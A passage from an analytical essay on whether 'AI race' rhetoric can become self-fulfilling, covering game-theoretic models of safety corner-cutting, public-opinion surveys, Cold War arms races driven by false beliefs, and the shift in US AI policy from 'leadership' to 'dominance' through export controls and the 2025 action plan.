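The leaders can't just agree to ignore him. Each gains if the other stands down, whatever he plans to do himself, so neither can tell from an appeal for calm what the other intends. A leader who doesn't respond may also look weak at home. The economists cite Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because of his handling of the Iranian hostage crisis. If hawkishness after a provocation makes B popular enough (a gain of more than 3 units in the invented game, with some technical conditions also met), no agreement between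 the two leaders to act more peacefully would hold.

A known pacifist, by contrast, can't calm anybody in this game. He would always send the soothing message, so it carries no information. This suggests that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice that researchers should promote positive narratives about AI may not work, at least when the audience already knows that those researchers want calm. Direct messages between leaders are more promising. In 2004, the same economists found that leaders could reduce the risk of conflict by exchanging peaceful messages.

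The result applies only where toughness on one side makes the other side tougher. If a country backs down when it expects its rival to be aggressive, the provocateur has no power. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2016), Baliga and Sjöström find that opponents tend to back down when conflict is very costly or when moving first brings only a small advantage. A defender of race framing could argue that conflict over AI would be very costly, so loud American determination would persuade China to give up. It would be odd for that defender to argue that moving first brings only a small advantage, since race framing usually rests on the belief that being first matters enormously.

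Not everyone who talks about an AI race resembles the extremist. An executive who sells AI to the military and knows what the defence ministry is thinking might come close. A journalist who uses the phrase "arms race" does not, because foreign governments have no reason to think he knows what his own government will do.

### How hostility and knowledge lower safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) starts with a race already under way and models how much safety the competitors would give up. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published it four years before Putin's school lesson. The three thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later criticized race rhetoric, for helpful discussions, so he already knew the model.

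In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

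When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, they all choose the same safety level:

*s* = *μ* / (*en*), if *μ* is less than *en*; otherwise *s* = 1.

The formula comes from balancing two effects of a tiny cut in safety. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and the team values winning *se* more than letting a rival win. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The teams keep cutting until *se*/*μ* equals 1/*n*.

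For two teams with *μ* = 1 and full enmity, *s* is 1/2, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time. If two teams halve their enmity, *s* rises to 1 and there is no risk of disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when each team knows its own skill, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

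| | *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | *μ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's skill | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Teams know only their own | 67% | 56% | 33% | 19% |
| Teams know everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% | 23% |

More hostility never makes the outcome safer, and in most of these cases it makes it much worse. The outcome is always safest when the teams know nothing, and usually most dangerous when they all know everything. The second column shows an exception, when skill counts for little and hostility is low. Larger values of *μ* reduce the danger because a team that can win on skill gains less by skimping on precautions.

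Race rhetoric could affect two of these quantities. Speeches that present a rival's success as a catastrophe raise *e*, and claims about how close the rival is affect what the teams believe about each other's skill. When every team knows everyone's skill, the leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by *e*. With any more safety, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If an alarming report convinces it that the lead is only 0.2, it drops its safety to 0.2, which raises the risk of disaster from 40% to 80%.

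That last step goes beyond the model, in which any information the teams have is accurate. But it shows how exaggerating a rival's progress could do harm even if the rival never heard the exaggeration. Scharre's warning about countries that endanger themselves by rushing works in much the same way.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. They also noted that secrecy can reduce the danger by keeping teams ignorant of each other, but makes it harder for them to build trust. In their deliberately simple model, cutting safety always makes a team faster, a single winner takes the prize, and teams cannot agree to slow down. The pressure to skimp on safety would be weaker if careful testing sometimes made a product better and quicker to sell, as it can in ordinary engineering.

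### Developers who copy each other

In the models above, the players work out their best choice. Han and colleagues instead used evolutionary game theory, in which a population of virtual developers copies whichever behaviour has been succeeding. The journal abstract of their *To Regulate or Not* (2020) starts from the Thomas theorem, by which the consequences of believing in an AI race can make it real, whether or not one existed before. It also says that rapid technical advances had caused anxiety and fear of missing out, which fostered the racing narrative.

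*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version, sets out the model in detail. Two developers need a certain number of rounds to reach supremacy in some field. Each round brings a small benefit, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. Developers who ignore safety save its cost and move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and an inspector may catch them. Some developers are always safe and some never are. Others start safely and then copy their competitor's last move.

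If supremacy is a long way off, the safe strategies tend to do better, because the benefits along the way matter more than the prize. If it is close, speed matters most, and the result depends on how likely a setback is. For example, if unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, everyone gets the prize sooner when all are unsafe, which is worth the risk as long as the chance of a setback is below 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. Above that, everyone would be better off if all were safe.

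But even when the chance of a setback is above 33%, an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. Unsafe behaviour therefore keeps its advantage, and others keep copying it, unless the chance is at least about 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between the two figures the dilemma zone, where the population drifts into unsafe behaviour although everyone would gain from safety. The zone is larger with more than two competitors. Regulation helps in the zone, but below 33% it would only delay benefits that were worth the risk.

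The model can't show that talk starts a race, because it assumes competition from the outset and its virtual developers have no beliefs for talk to change. But talk could matter by changing how long a government expects the race to last. A government that hears that supremacy is five years away, when it is really thirty, may act as if it were in a short race, where ignoring safety is advantageous, even though safety is usually the better choice in a long one.

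Han later tested a similar race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved a player one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but increased the risk of a setback for the winner, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

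The two researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players were about as reckless when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. For players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe themselves, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 or 1.9. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, but the evidence was weaker, since one of the main tests only just reached statistical significance and another didn't.

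So there is some evidence for the last link in the chain, in which a rival's racing provokes a response. But the finding is exploratory and needs repeating before anyone relies on it, and paid participants in a short game have little in common with a defence ministry. The participants were also reacting to what their opponents did, and every pair was in a race from the start, so the experiment can't show whether merely hearing about a race would have changed their choices.

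### Whether race language changes minds

Survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts to read and then ask everyone the same questions, test an earlier link. The best-known one on an AI arms race appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a report on American attitudes from the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, and the researchers registered their analysis in advance.

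All respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. A second read a short news article that quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. A third read that an arms race could increase the risk of catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. The fourth read the same warning with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. According to GovAI's *Appendix B*, respondents had an equal chance of being placed in each group, so each had roughly 500 people.

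Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so many people saw no conflict between arming and cooperating.

Neither the nationalist article nor the article with Hawking had an effect that the researchers could detect. The article with Musk's warning lowered support for military investment. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on the experiment, gives the reduction as 27%, but the report's summary says that support fell "slightly". The figure probably doesn't mean 27 percentage points, since a drop that large would hardly be slight.

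Everyone in the study, including those who read no article, had just learned that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of the race framing itself. That would have required another group that read about Chinese AI without any mention of a race. The results therefore count less against the warnings than they first appear to. The article that urged Americans to stay ahead of China didn't make them keener on military AI, and an article about the dangers of racing made them less keen. The second result suggests that a warning can work as Merton's "suicidal prophecy", by putting people off the behaviour that it predicts.

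More recent surveys measure public opinion but don't show what changed it. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* found that 43% of 3,488 adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. People over 65 were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to consider it highly important. More respondents thought China was ahead (36%) than thought the United States was (12%), and a third weren't sure. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* likewise found that the public cared strongly about staying ahead of China.

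Voters who want America to lead in AI don't necessarily want an unrestrained race. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh strict AI rules against the risk of losing the American lead to China, and a majority chose the rules (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). TIME reported another poll in which a large majority of voters doubted that competition with China justified unregulated development. These results may differ from Pew's partly because Pew asked how important leadership was, whereas Change Research asked what voters would give up for it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that survey results in this field depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing.

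In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a leader is more likely to respond to a provocation if voters would punish him for looking weak. Opinion polls suggest that American politicians could expect some credit for promising to lead in AI, but could also regulate it without losing most voters, even while their opponents were warning about China. If they refuse to regulate because of the race, public pressure is probably a small part of the reason.

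The polls are much weaker evidence of what officials believe. Survey respondents read one short article online, while a national security adviser hears about the AI race every week from colleagues whose budgets may depend on it, and also sees intelligence that the public doesn't. Zhang and Dafoe wrote that public opinion had so far had little influence on discussions of AI policy. For talk to start a race, someone in the rival country must also hear it. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents were all American, though they hoped to survey people in China later. Even a large Chinese survey would reveal little about the views of the few officials in Beijing who decide how fast to go.

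## Past arms races built on mistaken beliefs

Surveys rarely reach the officials who decide how fast a country arms, but for some older races historians can compare what those officials wrote at the time with what the rival really had. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl do this for the American atomic bomb and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. They argue that in both cases America's leading experts hurried to build a weapon because they wrongly thought a rival was doing the same, and came to regret it.

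They advised gathering better intelligence and distrusting alarmists. They didn't object to every crash programme, and they called Russia and the Chinese Communist Party very real threats.

### The German bomb

Leo Szilard and the other refugee physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared, with good reason, that Germany would get one first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had stayed in the country. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt.

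By the time the US Army took over the American project in the summer of 1942, Germany had nearly given up on building a bomb. Belfield and Ruhl write that Hitler decided against a crash programme that June. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the project's physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Historians tend to give Hitler a smaller role in the decision. The German army had reached much the same conclusion months earlier and given up control of the project, and Speer then settled for modest work on a reactor.

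The Allies had no solid proof that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb until November 1944, when Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the advancing armies, found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos at the end of that year because he had joined only to deter Hitler. Almost all his colleagues stayed. He later recalled that some wanted to see whether the physics would work, some hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested the first bomb in July.

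Fear of a German bomb led the United States to start the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4% of American output in 1944. The fear was not self-fulfilling, because Germany knew almost nothing about the project and so couldn't react to it. When Heisenberg and other captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima, they at first refused to believe the news.

The Soviet Union did react to the American project. Belfield and Ruhl point out that without it, Soviet spies would have had no secrets to steal, and Moscow would have taken longer to build its own bomb. But Soviet interest didn't begin with race rhetoric. In 1942 a young physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

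Whether the scientists made a mistake depends on what they could have known. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were "surely right" to press for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. Belfield and Ruhl also write that key participants such as Einstein later called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives. But Einstein had no part in building the bomb, and when he called signing the letter a mistake, he added that the danger from Germany gave him some justification.

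### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, followed in October. The United States responded by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA papers and essays. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States.

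Two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, later compared the forecasts that American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have:

| | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Forecast by the Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

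Belfield and Ruhl write that the Army and Navy doubted the missile gap and that others sidelined their views. But later in 1960 even these two services expected the Soviets to have about 50 ICBMs by mid-1961, more than ten times the real number. All the intelligence agencies had seen the Soviets test their first ICBM and assumed they would deploy it widely. The Soviets had instead decided to build very few of these unwieldy missiles and wait for a better model.

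Belfield and Ruhl also quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, who recalled that the official estimate of 1961 gave the Soviets "exactly four" ICBMs. But the estimate itself, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the number of launchers at 10 to 25, while the Air Force insisted on about 50. Analysts settled on four afterwards.

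Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did as much as anyone to spread the false belief. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported in 1961 that it was a bluff. Bird and Bird describe how the alarm suited people in the United States who wanted a larger military budget, a tougher foreign policy or a way to attack the Eisenhower administration. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a Soviet missile threat, made the highest forecasts. When the defence secretary said in January 1960 that there was no gap, senators questioned the head of the CIA for hours about why the estimates had changed.

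The false belief's effect on the American build-up is harder to judge, because Sputnik and the missile tests were real. A CIA talking paper, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), conceded that the agencies' estimates had contributed to the crisis but said they "did not cause it". It blamed the impression made by the Soviet surge from 1957 onwards, and public comparisons between what the Soviets might build and what the United States planned to build. The United States also kept building after it learned the belief was false, and its ICBM force stopped growing only in 1967, at 1,054 missiles.

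The missile gap was wrongly forecast for 1961 but had become real by 1972, when an arms control agreement credited the Soviet Union with about 1,600 ICBMs, including some still under construction. The American build-up was probably part of the reason. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. He had plenty of these, with 250 to 300 launchers by the 1961 estimate, and most historians think he sent them partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs and partly to protect Cuba. After he had to withdraw them, Moscow built ICBMs on a large scale.

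This is the Cold War case closest to a self-fulfilling prophecy. But according to the 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable and had been working on a better missile since about 1958. If so, the Soviets would have built a large force anyway, and the American buildup affected its size and timing.

Satellites settled the missile gap question by photographing launch sites. Belfield and Ruhl suspect that mistakes about software will be harder to correct. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could easily fake an advance in AI and its rivals might then spend heavily on copying something that doesn't work.

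### Soviet germ weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971–72 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972. The Soviet Union also signed, while building the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, dates the decision to start the new Soviet programme to between 1969 and 1971. That was before the treaty, so fear that the Americans would cheat on it can't have prompted the decision. But many Soviet officials apparently believed that Nixon's announcement was a lie. The former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his colleague Milton Leitenberg interviewed all had to attend briefings where the KGB told them that American work was continuing. Some thought the briefings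 crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation around American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial.

In the late 1960s, American intelligence ran a deception campaign implying that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. Garthoff's *Polyakov's Run* (2000) describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans, passed on false reports of this kind even after Nixon's decision. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" in their history of the Soviet programme, which the Federation of American Scientists summarises in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They say only that the campaign may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held.

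Ordinary publications may have had a similar effect. In 1970 an American army journal led with an article on "ethnic weapons", meaning biological agents that would harm only certain populations. Zilinskas notes that in the Soviet Union an article like that would almost always have had official approval, so Soviet officers may well have assumed this one did too. He can't prove this because Russia keeps the files closed. But careless talk could mislead a rival in this way if it doesn't know how freely people speak in the other country.

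Several of the programme's promoters had reasons that didn't depend on American cheating. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money for genetic engineering, in which his country lagged. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing germ-weapons programme, was defending it against colleagues who thought it useless now that the country had so many nuclear weapons. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence would have seen evidence that the American programme was over. The false belief may have persuaded the scientists and the undecided generals, while some people at the top used it as a pretext.

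Regardless of who in the Soviet Union believed that the United States still had a biological weapons programme, the belief did not become self-fulfilling. The United States never restarted its programme, perhaps partly because its intelligence on the Soviet one was so poor through the 1970s that it had little to react to. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme, toured American sites in December 1991 and later said that he had found no sign of weapons work. The Soviet Union had spent two decades racing against a programme that did not exist. The United States had gone well beyond verbal reassurance by destroying its weapons and opening its laboratories, but this had not been enough to end the race.

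### When playing down a rival is the mistake

In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, soon to be British prime minister, assured Parliament that Germany's air force was less than half as strong as Britain's in Europe and that Britain would keep a comfortable lead. The following May, he admitted that he had been completely wrong about the future. Germany was rearming fast, and Britain had begun to expand its own air force, but too slowly. Ministers who feared the cost and the voters had reasons to prefer lower estimates of German strength. Winston Churchill kept warning that Germany was overtaking Britain, which would now count as race framing, and he was right about the trend.

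The British example also counts against alarm. Churchill's figures were often too high, and by 1938 British planners were exaggerating how much damage German bombers could do to London. Fear of bombing was one reason the government gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia at Munich. Overrating a rival can lead a country to back down instead of racing, as can happen in Baliga and Sjöström's model when conflict looks very damaging.

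The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of these opposite mistakes in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his spiral model, both sides would settle for safety, but each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression, so threats provoke counter-threats. This is the security dilemma made worse by misperception. In his deterrence model, one side does want to expand, and it takes concessions or weak defences as a sign that nobody will fight. According to a course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, governments in both models adopt policies that lead to war because they wrongly expect the other side to comply. Those policies can be threats in a spiral, or conciliation when the rival is an aggressor.

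As in the assurance game, much depends on whether the rival would hold back if reassured. Jervis's models explain what follows from each kind of rival but don't identify which kind a government is facing, and a government usually has to decide long before any archive opens. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera also complains that Jervis never specified what a spiral consists of, and he thinks this hindered later research.

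These cases support part of what the critics of AI race framing feared. A false belief about a rival can start or speed up a weapons programme, and the programme can easily outlast the belief, as the American bomb and missile programmes both did. The cases give much less support to the idea that the rival then becomes what people feared. Only the Soviet missile build-up seems to fit that pattern, and it had other causes too. The cases also can't show how often such fears are false, because Belfield and Ruhl picked two that were. Fear of a rival's build-up would have been justified in the case of Germany in 1934.

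## How winning the race became US policy

The official aim of American AI policy changed from "leadership" in February 2019 to "dominance" by January 2025, and that July the White House published a plan called *Winning the Race*. One of the five claims drawn from the early warnings was that race framing would become policy. The orders, speeches and trade rules of those years give some idea of how closely changes in wording matched changes in policy.

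### From "leadership" to "as large of a lead as possible"

President Trump began the American AI Initiative with an executive order on 11 February 2019. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), does not contain the words "race" or "China". Its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance" the country's "leadership position" in developing and using AI. Most of the rest consists of administrative instructions to federal agencies. They had to give AI research priority in their budgets, open more of their data to outside researchers, favour AI in their fellowship programmes, and make AI easier to adopt while protecting privacy and civil liberties.

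The order describes rivals as a threat to a lead that the United States already had. Trump asked for a plan to protect the American advantage against "strategic competitors and adversarial nations", which officials had to deliver within 120 days and could classify. A country that was ahead in an innovation race and worried about theft might talk this way, and nothing in the order suggests that the race has a finish line.

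The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018, put winning at the centre of its final report in March 2021. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, who had started Project Maven as deputy defence secretary. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China", and that China was already America's equal in many areas of AI. *The Final Report* presents its recommendations as "a strategy for winning the AI era".

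The letter uses the word "race" only once, where Schmidt and Work say they want the United States to "race together with partners" towards things that benefit everybody, such as new vaccines. Xu Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that the commission thought the country could compete without ending joint research with China or cutting off all trade in technology. So the report fell well short of the winner-take-all approach that Pascal and Hwang had feared. It did ask for a lot of money, starting with $40 billion for AI research, and Schmidt and Work expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions.

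Some of that money would probably have gone to companies that the commissioners ran. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, the commissioners included the chief executive of Oracle, the next chief executive of Amazon, and senior scientists from Microsoft and Google. The Microsoft and Google scientists abstained from two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest.

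The commission closed in 2021, and Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to carry on its work. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change in policy at the group's conference on 16 September 2022. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that the government had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said this was no longer enough for some technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

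Under a sliding scale, a rival's progress need not be a problem. If Chinese factories learn to make a better chip, American companies can sell China a slightly better one too, and the gap stays at two generations as long as American technology has also advanced. When the goal is instead the largest possible lead, any Chinese advance counts as an American loss. Sullivan never used the word "race" in the speech, but his goal fits the definition of race framing better than anything in the 2019 order.

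He also said the sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had shown that export controls, previously a way to prevent harm, could become "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries and, over time, weakening their armed forces. In a security dilemma, a government targeted by such controls has little reason to see them as defensive.

### The October 2022 export controls

Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security set out the rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Companies now needed a licence to sell China supercomputer parts or the most powerful AI chips.

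The bureau also tried to stop China from making such chips itself. Suppliers needed a licence to send equipment to any factory in China that made processors with features of 16 or 14 nanometres or smaller, or memory chips above a certain density. Officials would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for foreign-owned ones. American citizens also needed a licence to help run these factories. Some of the rules covered goods made in other countries. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) write that these rules applied to American chip-making equipment anywhere in the world and left China few other places to buy advanced chips.

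The bureau justified the rules by saying that China used these chips to develop weapons of mass destruction and autonomous military systems, and to commit human rights abuses. One official, Thea Rozman Kendler, also mentioned China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The bureau didn't mention a race or AGI in its announcement, but at a public briefing on 13 October it linked the rules to Sullivan's speech and quoted his phrase about the largest possible lead, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

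The regulators made this link between framing and policy themselves, and the public record is unlikely to contain a much more direct one. But it doesn't show that the speech led to the rules. Officials could hardly have drafted such complicated rules in three weeks, and the bureau had announced its review of China policy in July and had already restricted sales by certain companies. Sullivan was probably explaining a decision the administration had already mostly made.

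Officials who moved between institutions seem to have spread these ideas more than speeches did. In 2021, the NSCAI recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment. According to Yi-Ling Liu's 2026 Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, WIRED later traced the key work on the 2022 rules to a handful of officials who had known each other at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the NSCAI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had published the model in *Racing to the Precipice*.

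The controls then kept growing. The original rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, slowed the links and went on selling in China. In October 2023 the bureau removed link speed from the test, and Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip with much less computing power. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo describes two years of steady action against Chinese firms after Sullivan's speech. This was predictable, because a country that wants the largest possible lead has no obvious point at which to stop, and any chip China could still buy might be restricted next.

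### Racing and regulating under Biden

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden issued on 30 October, is mainly about AI safety. It begins by saying that AI has extraordinary potential "for both promise and peril", and the first dangers it lists are fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation. Biden used emergency powers to make companies report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. The order also aimed for the United States to lead in AI, and one of its principles was that responsible innovation would allow this.

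On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed a memorandum to the national security agencies on American leadership in AI, the use of AI for national security, and safe and trustworthy AI. It required the defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and directed the AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, to test companies' models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. The memorandum also argued that safety depended on American leadership, because if the United States lost its technological edge, less scrupulous governments would set the standards, and safety and human rights would suffer everywhere.

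Biden took the same position in his farewell address on 15 January 2025. As *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes, he warned that without safeguards AI could create new threats, and in the same passage insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it.

In private, his officials apparently cared more about the race than the public documents suggest. Axios reporters who spoke to them that month wrote that the officials had worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the blunter part of the report, that everything was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Liu writes that after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people in Washington came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a decisive strategic advantage. These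 beliefs implied that the United States had to reach AGI first, and that withholding chips was the way to slow China down.

The evidence that the wish for a lead in AGI motivated the export controls is weaker than it looks. The officials who spoke to Axios did so anonymously, days before leaving office, when they had reason to give their policies a single grand purpose. The Wire China, in an article critical of the race framing, says only that this wish "reportedly" helped to motivate the controls. ChatGPT was released after the first controls, so any alarm it caused could have motivated only the later ones. Sullivan, summarizing the policy on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, said the administration chose to "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition" so that it didn't turn into conflict.

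The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was much less guarded. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes its November 2024 recommendation that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was an awkward model, because it continued after the German bomb that had justified it turned out not to exist. Congress didn't have to act on the recommendation.

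Biden's last major step on chips, in January 2025, widened the controls to most of the world. Under the "diffusion rule", about eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips freely, most other countries could buy them up to a limit, and China stayed shut out. The rule also covered the trained parameters of the most advanced unpublished models. It made sense as a way to stop a rival from reaching AGI first, because otherwise Chinese companies could get or rent the chips through a third country. Within months, though, the goal was to have the whole world using American technology, and the rule made much less sense for that purpose.

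### "Dominance" under Trump

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model, that day. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 gave Sacks a good argument, but Trump had already promised during the campaign to repeal the order on his first day, as Responsible Statecraft reported before the election.

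Three days later the White House ordered officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to write an action plan. The new order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump's 2019 order had used the same verbs, but their object was American leadership in AI. Dominance means having power over others, whereas a leader can have close and prosperous followers.

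JD Vance, the vice-president, took this message to an international summit in Paris on 11 February. Biden's officials had argued that the United States should lead so that AI would be safe. Vance told the summit, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said it would be won by building power stations and chip factories. He acknowledged that some safety concerns remained but treated them as a distraction from the opportunity. This was more or less the attitude that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected race rhetoric to encourage.

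By then both parties were using the framing. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had "to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes both, along with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

The action plan came out on 23 July 2025 as *Winning the Race*. Its first sentence says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and the introduction compares this to the space race. The plan recommends removing regulations, discouraging state AI laws, speeding up data centre construction and buying more AI for the government, particularly the Defense Department.

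It also contained more about safety than its title suggested. It called for the government to fund research into how AI systems reach their decisions and how people can keep control of them, and to test the most advanced models for national security risks. It even called for stricter enforcement of the export controls. Similar proposals would have fitted easily into Biden's memorandum, but safety was now one of many tasks on the way to winning and no longer a reason for wanting to win.

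The phrase then became routine. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, with an order that said America was in a race for global technology dominance and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. A December order against state AI laws says that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". Trump's 2019 order on American leadership in AI did not use the word "race".

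### A new finish line, and chips for China

Under Biden, as far as his officials' private remarks can be trusted, winning meant reaching AGI before China. Several of Trump's advisers didn't expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant instead that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is everything needed to run AI, from chips and data centres to the models and applications built on them.

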